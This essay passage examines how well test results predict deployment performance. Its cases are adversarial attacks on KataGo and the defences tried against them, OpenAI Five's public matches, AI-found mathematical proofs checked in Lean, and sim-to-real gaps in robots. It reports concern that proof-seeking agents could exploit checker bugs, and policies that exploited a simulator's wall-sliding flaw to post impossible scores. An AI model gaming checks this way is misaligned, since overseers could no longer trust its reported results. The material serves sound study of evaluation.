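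The attacker first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. This tactic won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers blocked it with a hand-written rule about passing and trained a new attacker. The new attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

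Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program evaluates before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, and the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. With ten million visits, which take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Because the sample is so small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

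The attacker was nonetheless a poor Go player that lost to human amateurs. It beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, so the three form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. No set of chess-style ratings can fit all three results, because ratings place every player on a single scale.

People can also learn the method. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) recounts a win over KataGo by Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player. Pelrine studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the ring attack against several other leading programs.

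KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts had used it for practice and analysis, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited these weaknesses. About three years of ordinary use had produced evidence that KataGo was superhuman, but almost none about how it would perform against someone trying to make it fail.

### What an average leaves open

A short calculation shows why the two kinds of evidence are so different. Suppose a program meets several types of opponent. Let qᵢ be the share of its games against type i, and lᵢ the share of those games that it loses. Its average loss rate is

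L = q₁l₁ + q₂l₂ + … + qₙlₙ.

No term in the sum can be negative, so qᵢlᵢ is at most L, and therefore

lᵢ ≤ L / qᵢ.

If the program loses 1% of all its games, it can lose at most 10% of its games against a type of opponent that it faces in a tenth of them. But it could lose every game against a type that it faces in only one game in a thousand and still have an overall loss rate of 1%.

The transport formula from the previous section cannot correct for this, because it requires a success rate for every type of opponent, and the games that established KataGo's reputation included hardly any ring attacks. An attacker also chooses the mix of cases after studying the program, and will use only the type that the program handles worst. The relevant figure is then the worst case, the largest lᵢ.

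A program's exploitability is the gap between its worst-case result and the result of perfect play. Nobody can compute this exactly for a game as large as Go. A successful attack puts a lower bound on it, but a failed attack may only mean that the attacker didn't search hard enough.

### Attempts to harden Go programs

Training KataGo on the attack protected it against the original attacker, but not against one that was trained further. In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with a ring attack under way. By May 2023 the original attacker could not win any of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved network, and it won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the ring.

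In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied three defences more thoroughly. They wanted a program that would avoid game-losing blunders a human wouldn't make, take a lot of compute to attack, and overcome its weaknesses by searching more.

The researchers first tested later versions of KataGo, which had received much more of Wu's training. They then ran their own training, in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve over nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. For the third defence, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer. KataGo's network processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that it might have learned a local test of whether a group of stones is safe, which then fails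 on large rings. A vision transformer might avoid this because it can relate distant parts of the board directly.

All three defended programs lost to attackers trained specifically against them:

| Defended program | Attacker | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
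| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round defender | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round defender | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round defender | Separately trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot make the recapture it needs because a rule forbids repeating positions. The other attacks all use rings, and the differences in their shape barely affect how hard they are for a person to stop. The nine-round defender had learned to win more than 95% of its games against each attacker used in its training, but this skill did not help it against the next variation.

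The defences did help. At 4,096 visits, the original attack won 97% of games against the unprotected KataGo, but the separately trained attack on the nine-round defender almost stopped working. More search also helped the December 2023 network, which lost 27% of games at 65,536 visits according to *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same research. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes much less computation than finding it. In their arms race, the attacker's training took 18 times as much computation as the defender's.

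The transformer result makes the network design an unlikely cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. Training against a varied population of opponents might work better, but they did not test this.

Later work has improved both the defences of game-playing programs and the search for their weaknesses. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines the two network designs and reports that the ring attacker's average chance of success fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. The paper leaves other attack strategies to future research, so the result is better evidence that the new network resists a known attack than that it would resist one designed for it. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that looks for varied situations in which a game-playing agent fails, without first training an attacker. Searches of this kind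 that need less computation could supply more training examples, but they would be just as useful to someone planning an attack.

These win rates are for particular programs, the latest from May 2024, and don't show that every later version has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

### OpenAI Five's public matches

For comparison, the people who looked for weaknesses in OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system that Chollet used as an example of bought skill, had no copy of the program to train against. A few days after the system beat the world champions in April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against it online. OpenAI (2019) said beforehand that it wanted to learn how far people could exploit the system, because it knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier one-against-one version.

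*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that players could choose from only 17 of the game's 117 characters, and that the game left out items that let one player control several units at once. In training, the system played 80% of its games against its current version and 20% against older ones.

Over four days it played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. The wins include 3,140 games that the human teams abandoned, sometimes before play had properly begun. Without those games, the win rate is 99.0%.

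Only 29 teams beat the system, and one of them accounted for ten of its 42 losses. ONE Esports reports that this team won its ten games in a row using a consistent method. Its players avoided group fights, attacked along separate paths, used invisibility to escape, and bought items suited to destroying buildings. A team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts, so this team had almost certainly found a method that worked most of the time. The system's average win rate of 99.4% was therefore a very poor guide to its chances against this team.

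Chollet's statement that the public found reliable ways to win is fair for this team, but there is little evidence that many others did so. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that only three teams won three games in a row. It also quotes Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, as saying that nobody had found the easy exploits that work on hand-programmed bots, and that this made the company more confident it could make future systems robust in real-world use.

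Four days of play could not justify that much confidence. The average team played just over two games, which left little time to discover a weakness and practise exploiting it. A member of the defeated champion team had predicted, in an interview that Irpan (2019) quotes, that his team would win "very very reliably" if it could play 50 games. OpenAI retired the system after the event, so nobody tested this prediction. On the other hand, thousands of people were deliberately trying to beat OpenAI Five, whereas most of KataGo's users were not looking for ways to break it. The matches are decent evidence that OpenAI Five had no flaw an ordinary player could find in an afternoon, but little evidence of how it would fare against an opponent with weeks to prepare or a copy to train against.

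### Where ordinary strength is enough

In Go, these losses are rare and contrived, and they leave the program's ordinary strength intact. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start, which 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts at about 17 points. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin won the match 2–1, mainly by avoiding fights and protecting the early lead, and that most observers had thought even one win would be a success.

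The best player in the world needed two extra stones and a tight limit on KataGo's thinking time to win by conventional means. Pelrine, an amateur, had given a KataGo bot nine stones and won. The versions and conditions differed, so the results aren't exactly comparable, but both are consistent with KataGo being far stronger than people in normal play and having a serious weakness outside it.

The reply holds for deployments where cases arise independently of the program's weaknesses. A player who uses KataGo to review a game wants good advice and has no reason to build strange rings. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) also uses KataGo this way, to measure how tense a position is, and finds that the measurements are stable when KataGo searches more or less deeply. Average performance over typical positions is a sensible basis for trusting such uses, as long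 as the positions stay typical.

The reply fails when somebody gains from the program's mistakes and can choose the situations it faces. If the same version of KataGo played strangers for prize money, its record against honest opponents would be a poor predictor of its losses, because one player could find a winning trick and everyone else could copy it. Fraud detectors and spam filters face opponents like this, as does an AI shop agent whose customers try to talk it into discounts. Wang and colleagues warn of similar failures in automated trading and self-driving cars. Trading is the closer parallel, since other traders profit directly from a program's errors, while most people on the road don't want to cause a crash.

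Even against deliberate attackers, an operator may be able to tolerate the weakness if each failure does little harm and is easy to notice. A spam filter can let through a new kind of message, learn from it and block later ones like it. Wu dealt with the original ring attack in the same way. This works less well for a system that moves large sums of money, because the first successful attack may cost more than the system has earned.

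## Mathematical proofs and what they show about other work

KataGo can still lose its next game, however many it has won, whereas a valid mathematical proof cannot later be refuted. People nevertheless compare AI's results in mathematics with its results in games. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many say it has solved chess and Go. They quote the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who called OpenAI's main result of September 2026 "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment".

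### What AI had proved by December 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Williams (2026) describes this in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* as the first time a language model had settled a somewhat famous problem. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and in October it released hundreds of results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely fast algorithms can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems.

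The Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. It dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero. An equivalent version is about prime numbers. If π(x) is the number of primes up to x, and Li(x) is the standard estimate of that number, the hypothesis is that

|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C √x log x

for some constant C and all x from 2 upwards. In other words, the estimate is never far wrong. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof while working with the company's model Claude.

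Four days later, OpenAI released a 111-page proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) contrasts this result with the long-standing conjecture that the exponent is 2. The exponent measures how the number of operations needed to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers grows with n. The method taught in schools takes about n³ operations, which is 10¹² for n = 10,000, while n^(9/4) is 10⁹. This comparison ignores constant factors, which can be so large that a method with a better exponent is slower at every size anyone uses. The theorem holds wherever anyone applies it, but an engineer who wants faster software would still have to test the method.

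### How a proof checker settles success

Lean is a language for writing mathematics precisely enough that a computer can check it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) dates it to 2013. A small core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. This is a far stricter test than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing, as Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*.

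Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, without a paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Volunteers had confirmed that the formal statement expresses the hypothesis correctly, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that the proof is valid. They tested the proof's validity with several checkers written in different programming languages, in case one had a bug.

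*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains why the Riemann proof was checked so carefully. During 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and people began to wonder whether an agent asked for a proof might exploit a bug instead of doing the work. Breitner has not seen an agent do this without being told to, but developers did find several bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Breitner therefore wrote one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof and formally proved that this checker cannot accept a false proof.

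One recent case shows how much faster machine checking can be than ordinary review. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

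Lean checks only the formal proof. Torres also summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which shows that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. When the two differ, readers of the written proof can't rely on Lean's check of the formal one.

For the theorem itself, the test setting and the deployment setting are the same, so mathematicians can use the Riemann hypothesis from now on, whatever else Claude can or cannot do. One proof shows that Claude can produce work of this difficulty with an expert's help, but estimating its success rate would also require counting failures. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes a failure from August, when an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and could not, but improved a known bound on a related question.

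### Why mathematics may be a flattering sample

Success with mathematical proofs may not carry over to other work, mainly because mathematics gives an AI system unusually good feedback. Wei points out that some tasks are far easier to verify than to solve, and formal proofs are an extreme case, since finding one may take years and checking it may take hours. A developer can use a proof checker to reward correct proofs during training and to discard failed attempts when the system is in use.

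*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) shows the second use. Its agent proposes proofs with a language model and checks them in Lean. It solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and proved 44 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences, for hundreds of dollars per problem. A basic version that alternated between proposing and checking solved the same Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest ones.

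A checker can make an unreliable system useful for proving theorems. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt. In 500 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%, and a perfect checker will pick out any correct proof. Without a checker, somebody has to find the correct proofs, about five on average, among the 500 attempts.

An imperfect checker loses much of this benefit. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct and f the chance that the checker accepts a wrong one. If it always accepts correct attempts, then

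share of accepted attempts that are correct = p / (p + (1 − p) f).

If 1% of attempts are correct (p) and the checker passes all of those but also 5% of the wrong ones (f), only about 17% of the answers it passes are correct. Training the system on the checker's verdicts would also reward it for the wrong answers that pass.

Judging a system's general ability by its proofs means judging it on tasks where it had the best practice and the most opportunity to discard mistakes. Companies may also choose such tasks deliberately, because a success that Lean has confirmed is hard to dispute. By this argument, the same system should do worse on work of similar difficulty where checking is slow or unreliable, but the argument doesn't show how much worse.

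### Planning and error correction in long proofs

One can argue, however, that a very long proof requires the same abilities as a large engineering project or a drug development programme. Trying things at random won't complete such a proof. The system has to divide the problem into parts, keep track of what it has established, notice when an approach is failing and go back.

The scale of the recent work supports this argument. OpenAI ran thousands of agents on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, and they exchanged 2.7 million messages, according to 홍 (2026), in *AI 수학풀이, 인류 지적활동 위협"⋯필즈상 25인의 경고*. That is more than eight messages a second. So many agents needed some form of coordination to keep working on compatible parts of one mathematical argument.

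It remains unclear whether the system noticed its own mistakes or relied on Lean to reject them, because the finished proof would look the same either way. Without any correction, a system that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would get a whole 1,000-step proof right only 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If the system can notice its own mistakes, that ability might well be useful in a hospital or a law firm. But if Lean rejected each bad step until the system produced a good one, the reliability would disappear in any job without an equivalent of Lean.

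Proofs in ordinary language are better evidence on this point, because Lean cannot check them directly. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) examined the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems. Each model had one submission per problem, and its five proofs contained no logical gaps. Epoch AI thought this was the most interesting part of the result, since many fields have no automatic check but do have experts who can recognise good work. It was otherwise unimpressed. The five solved problems scored between 5 and 25 on a difficulty scale devised by the coach of the US team, while the unsolved one scored 50, so the results showed better reliability on problems that were already within reach.

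Claude's improved bound in August 2026 is evidence from much higher-level mathematics. Claude offered to write the result up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians then examined the work while Claude and another member of staff produced a Lean version. If Claude found the argument before anyone formalised it, it must have caught many of its own errors, which makes it harder to attribute all of the reliability to Lean.

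A human did some of the planning for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge began in a simpler mathematical setting and steered the search towards another, where two ideas seemed likely to combine. By Alpöge's account, Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Torres cites a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The October results are therefore better evidence that a system can plan on its own, though none is as famous.

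### Evidence on whether the ability spreads

In August 2026, language models' skill was markedly uneven even within mathematics, which would be surprising if it came from a general ability. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, observed that almost all of the most famous problems the models had solved by then involved a counterexample. One was the first construction of a non-sofic group, whose existence had been a leading open question in algebra. Models could also prove hard theorems. One possible reason for the imbalance is that a model searching for a counterexample can try many candidates and discard those that fail. Gowers warns, however, that this category of problem is hard to define, because a logician can rephrase many ordinary theorems so that they assert the existence of an example.

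Gowers also reasoned that models could not yet be better than people at every part of mathematics, because they are so fast that they would already be producing a flood of results. OpenAI's mass release came two months later, and the Riemann proof, which is not a counterexample, came the month after that. Gowers had expected the post to become outdated quickly. Forecasters also had trouble keeping up. Williams reports that a panel of experienced forecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved before the end of the year. A weakness in today's systems is therefore poor evidence that next year's will share it, at least where feedback is easy to get.

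Training experiments test more directly whether mathematical skill carries over to other work. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that did well at mathematics had not transferred their gains to other domains. The researchers then trained versions of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. Versions trained by reinforcement learning also did well in other domains, while versions trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some of their general ability. The training method therefore seems to matter as much as the subject.

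Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, applied reinforcement learning to six kinds of problem. Models improved readily at mathematics, coding and science when trained on problems from other domains. They improved much at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables only when trained on problems of the same kind. Cheng and colleagues link this difference to how often each domain appeared in a model's original training text. On this account, training on mathematics helps a model use what it has already learned, but helps less with unfamiliar work.

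Both experiments used models far weaker than those of late 2026, and both used benchmarks to measure how far skill spread. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, is also limited by its reliance on benchmarks. A model with a high score in mathematics usually has a high index, as the correlations between benchmarks would suggest, but the index can include only tasks that somebody has found a way to score. It mostly lacks the tasks with slow or disputed feedback that would decide between the two arguments. Tests of work that depends on judgement, which METR has tried to conduct, would be more informative.

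Williams thinks models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Reinforcement learning on mathematics has improved some other skills, so mathematical ability is probably not completely separate from the rest. But models could still be much better at mathematics than at other work, and an employer would need to know whether they are.

### Answers as a proxy for understanding

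*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), a statement by 25 Fields Medalists, disputes that solving famous problems is the right measure even within mathematics. It calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. The signatories fear that companies will now mass-produce answers without that process, and they expect other professions to face the same problem.

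Chollet's argument about chess has a parallel in mathematics. A person who proves a great theorem has almost always gained some insight that they can pass on, so the proof is good evidence of that insight. This may not hold when a machine produces the proof. The Riemann proof is an extreme case. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) quotes him as calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". So far, the proof has settled whether the hypothesis is true without helping people understand why.

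In the transport formula, the outcome has changed from "Lean accepts the proof" to "mathematicians understand more". Counting accepted proofs can't measure how often understanding follows. Sometimes it follows quickly. OpenAI published its faster method for multiplying matrices in October, and by the 27th of that month Shpilka (2026) had written *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

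Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, describes a spectrum from mathematicians who work on problems to gain understanding to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. He does not think either attitude is wrong. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind predicts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He notes that the human proof of the classification of finite simple groups already covers thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb.

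Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that people cannot leave the understanding to someone else and just ask for the answers they need, because without understanding they cannot work out what to ask. If that is right, even an AI system that answers every well-posed question leaves its users to come up with the questions. The famous problems in mathematics had already been posed, some of them more than a century ago, but a company with falling sales or a doctor with a puzzling patient must first decide what the problem is.

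### Whether science and medicine will follow

Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, rejects the prediction that AI will succeed in physics, engineering and medicine as it has in mathematics. Some people who make this prediction think mathematics came first only because its results were the easiest to verify. Frank argues that mathematics suits machines because it consists of formal rules, like chess, whereas other sciences depend on experiments whose results nobody can derive from axioms.

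The first half of this argument is weak. Knowing the rules lets mathematicians check whether a proof is valid, but it doesn't show them how to find one, and they have failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years. The point about experiments is stronger, although human scientists can't foresee the results either. The need for experiments limits how fast anyone can make progress, but it doesn't show that people will keep an advantage over machines.

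The severity of the limit depends on how much time and what resources each check requires. Suppose a system needs 10,000 checked attempts to master some skill. If each check takes a minute of computing, a thousand machines will finish in ten minutes. If each check is a clinical trial that follows 200 patients for a year, the system needs two million patients. Later attempts also build on the results of earlier ones, so training proceeds in rounds, and 50 rounds of such trials would take 50 years.

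Supporters of the prediction can reply that checking comes to take less work, as it did in mathematics. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) discusses the de Bruijn factor, the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human version, and notes that earlier formalisation projects needed teams of volunteers to fill in the details. Lean could check a proof quickly, but only after somebody had filled in those details, so verification took a lot of work until AI models learned to write the code.

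Similar savings are likely wherever the main expense in checking is skilled work at a computer. AI might analyse a trial's data in an afternoon, but it cannot shorten the time a tumour takes to return. Researchers can use a quicker measure instead, such as a scan after six weeks, but some treatments that improve the scan will not help the patient, so the check will accept some wrong answers. When most candidates are bad, even a small error rate means that many of the accepted ones are bad too, as the 17% in the earlier example shows.

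The prediction could also come true without fast checks, if general ability carried over from mathematics well enough that a system needed only a few experiments. A system that proposed a useful drug one time in three would hardly need a fast checker. The cross-domain experiments have only begun to test whether training on mathematics can bring a system to that level.

The sciences will therefore probably not follow mathematics all at once. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* already reports uses in optimisation and quantum optics, where researchers can settle some questions by proof. Much of engineering lies between these fields and medicine in how easily results can be checked. A simulator can test a bridge or a walking robot thousands of times before anyone builds it, but the tests are accurate only where the simulator matches the physical world.

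## Robots trained in simulation

A computer can simulate Go exactly, but every simulation of a physical place leaves something out. Roboticists use simulators anyway, because a real robot learns slowly, breaks and needs someone to watch it, while one computer can run thousands of simulated robots at once. They train a policy, a program that turns sensor readings into movements, and hope it also works on the real robot. Some policies trained in simulation have beaten human champions in a physical sport. Another succeeded in three-quarters of its simulated attempts but failed every time in a real house.

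### Where simulators go wrong

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real surroundings, from the performance gap, which is the difference in how well a policy does in each. For a policy π, the performance gap (often called the sim-to-real gap) is

|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|,

where J is the policy's average score, such as its success rate. No simulator closes the reality gap completely. The performance gap can still be small if the policy doesn't depend on whatever the simulator gets wrong.

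Contact is especially hard to simulate. When a finger presses on an object, both may deform, friction changes with speed, and the surfaces can stick, slip or separate. To save computing time, simulators reduce this to a few contact points and simple springs, so a grasp that holds in simulation may slip in reality. Most simulated motors deliver force the instant a command arrives, while real ones lag and weaken as the battery drains. Many simulated cameras leave out lens flare and distortion from fast movement, and simulated depth sensors leave out much of the noise in real ones.

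Such errors do more damage in a robot than in a program that labels photographs, because each movement affects what the robot senses next. After misjudging one distance, the robot may end up in a position it never encountered in training, where it is more likely to misjudge the next one.

A policy can also learn to exploit a simulator's errors. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) describes this in Habitat, a simulator of building interiors. When a simulated robot hit a wall, Habitat let it slide along the surface. The scoring treated the move as a straight line from start to finish, even where that line passed through the wall. Policies trained by reinforcement learning used this to take shortcuts, and some of their routes were scored as shorter than the shortest possible route. This fails on a real robot, which stops when its bumper touches something.

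*Physical AI* (2026) describes two gaps that are easier to miss. Training may not cover the objects and starting positions that the robot will meet, and the simulator may count a result as a success that would be a failure in reality, such as a part that is pushed in to the right depth but would not stay there. The transport formula can correct for a different mix of objects, but not for inaccurate contact physics or a flawed success criterion.

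### Finding objects in real homes

In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (2022), Gervet, Chintala and colleagues tested three approaches on a robot that had to find a chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, television or bed in a home it had never seen. Each approach had 60 attempts across six homes.

The end-to-end approach used one neural network to turn camera images into movements. In the modular approach, one network labelled the objects in each image, and the program placed them on an overhead map of the home. A second network used the map to choose where to look next, and a conventional planner worked out the route. The classical approach was the same except that it always headed for the nearest unexplored area.

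The modular system succeeded in 81% of attempts in simulation and 90% in real homes, and the classical system in 78% and 80%. Gervet and colleagues report that the end-to-end approach fell from 77% to 23%, but these two figures come from different versions of the network. The researchers trained four versions, gave each one ten attempts in one real home, and then tested the best one in all six homes.

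| System | Success in simulation | Success in one real home (10 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, version 1 | 77% | 0% |
| End-to-end, version 2 | 71% | 0% |
| End-to-end, version 3 | 61% | 10% |
| End-to-end, version 4 | 48% | 30% |
| Classical | 78% | 90% |
| Modular | 81% | 90% |

Version 4 later had a success rate of 23% across the six homes, about half its earlier rate. Version 1, which had scored 77%, never succeeded in a real home.

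The three approaches ranked in the same order in simulation as in the real world, but their simulated scores were almost equal, while one did far worse than the others in the real world. Among the end-to-end versions, those with higher simulated scores did worse in the real world. The difference between zero and three successes in ten attempts could be luck, but a developer who chose by simulated score would have picked a version that failed all ten.

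The main cause was the difference between simulated and real images. Habitat builds its homes from 3D scans, which don't look quite like photographs. Gervet and colleagues measured the effect on networks that label objects, using a precision score between 0 and 1. A network trained on real photographs scored 0.50 on real images and 0.35 on simulated ones. A network trained on simulated images scored 0.45 on simulated images and 0.10 on real ones. This problem affects an end-to-end policy at every step of a long route.

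In the modular system, only the labelling network receives images, and it was trained on real photographs. The part trained in simulation receives only the map, which looks the same whether the couch in one corner is real or simulated. In a selection diagram, simulation and the real world differ in how they produce images, and the map blocks the path from that difference to the robot's choice of where to go.

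Further training in the simulator may even have hurt performance in the real home. Version 3 differed from version 4 only in having an extra stage of reinforcement learning, and it scored higher in simulation but lower in the real home.

The modular system scored similarly in simulation and in real homes, but it failed for different reasons. Five of its six real failures came from the depth sensor, which misread mirrors and television screens or registered a doorway as blocked. Habitat assumed perfect depth sensing, so these failures could not occur there. Most simulated failures came from flaws in the scans, so an engineer who used the simulator to decide what to fix would have worked mainly on problems that don't exist in a real home.

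Gervet and colleagues had to correct the simulator's grading. They reclassified 157 of the 1,093 simulated attempts as successes because the robot had reached an object of the right type that nobody had labelled. Without this correction, the modular system's simulated score would have been 67%.

### Varying the simulation: OpenAI's robot hand

One way to narrow the gap is to make the simulator more accurate. Another is domain randomization, which varies the simulated world so much during training that the real world is just one more variation. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used it to train a five-fingered hand at OpenAI entirely in simulation. Conventional software worked out which faces to turn, so the policy only had to learn how to move the cube.

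In earlier work the team had chosen by hand how much to vary each property of the simulation. For the Rubik's cube they automated the choice:

1. Training starts in a single simulated world that matches measurements of the real hand.
2. The program picks one property, such as friction, and sets it to the edge of its current range. It draws the other properties at random from their own ranges.
3. It runs the policy in many such worlds and averages the number of goals reached.
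4. If the average is high enough, the program widens the range. If the average is too low, it narrows the range.
5. Between these tests, the policy trains in worlds drawn at random from all the current ranges.

For the upper edge H of a range, the rule in step 4 is

H becomes H + Δ if the average is at least t_high, and H − Δ if it is at most t_low,

where Δ is a fixed step and the two thresholds are set in advance. The ranges therefore grow only as fast as the policy can cope. By the end, the simulated cube measured anything from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres across, and gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, although on Earth it is always close to 9.8.

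No single way of moving the fingers works in all these simulated worlds. Akkaya and colleagues found that the policy network used its memory to adapt during an attempt. In simulation, the first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which averaged 4 seconds. When the researchers erased the memory partway through, the flips slowed down and then sped up again. A small separate network, given the memory's contents after a few seconds of handling, could usually classify the cube as larger or smaller than average. These results fit Richens and Everitt's argument that an agent must learn how its environment works to do well under many changes to it.

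The researchers first compared training methods on a simpler task, turning a block to one requested position after another. An attempt ended at the first failure or after 50 successes. They tested each policy in 500 simulated attempts and ten real ones.

| Training | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
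| Automatic ranges, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first policy did slightly better than the second in simulation, but on the real robot hand the second did about five times as well. One reason is that the simulated test used the manually chosen ranges, which were the conditions the first policy had trained in.

Results on real hardware can also go out of date. A policy from the earlier project had averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand, but it averaged 4.0 when the researchers ran it again on the updated equipment.

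The Rubik's cube was harder. Solving a full scramble took 43 steps, counting face turns and flips of the whole cube. The best policy completed at least half of the steps in six of ten attempts and all of them in two. These attempts used a cube with internal sensors that measured how far each face had turned. With cameras alone, the policy got halfway twice and never finished.

Small chances of error compound over many steps, as they do in a long proof. If the hand completed each step 97% of the time, independently of the others, it would get through 22 steps in 51% of attempts and 43 steps in 27%. These rates roughly match the results with the sensor-equipped cube.

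Domain randomization greatly reduced the vision network's error on real images. Without it, the network's estimates of the cube's orientation were off by about 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones. With it, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees. Because randomization slightly increased the error in simulation, a developer who looked only at simulated errors would have left it out.

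With this method, developers can vary only what they have thought to include, although the OpenAI team also used random disturbances to stand in for effects they hadn't modelled. Starting with very wide ranges also slows learning, so the program widened them gradually. Training the policy took about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

### Correcting the simulation: racing drones

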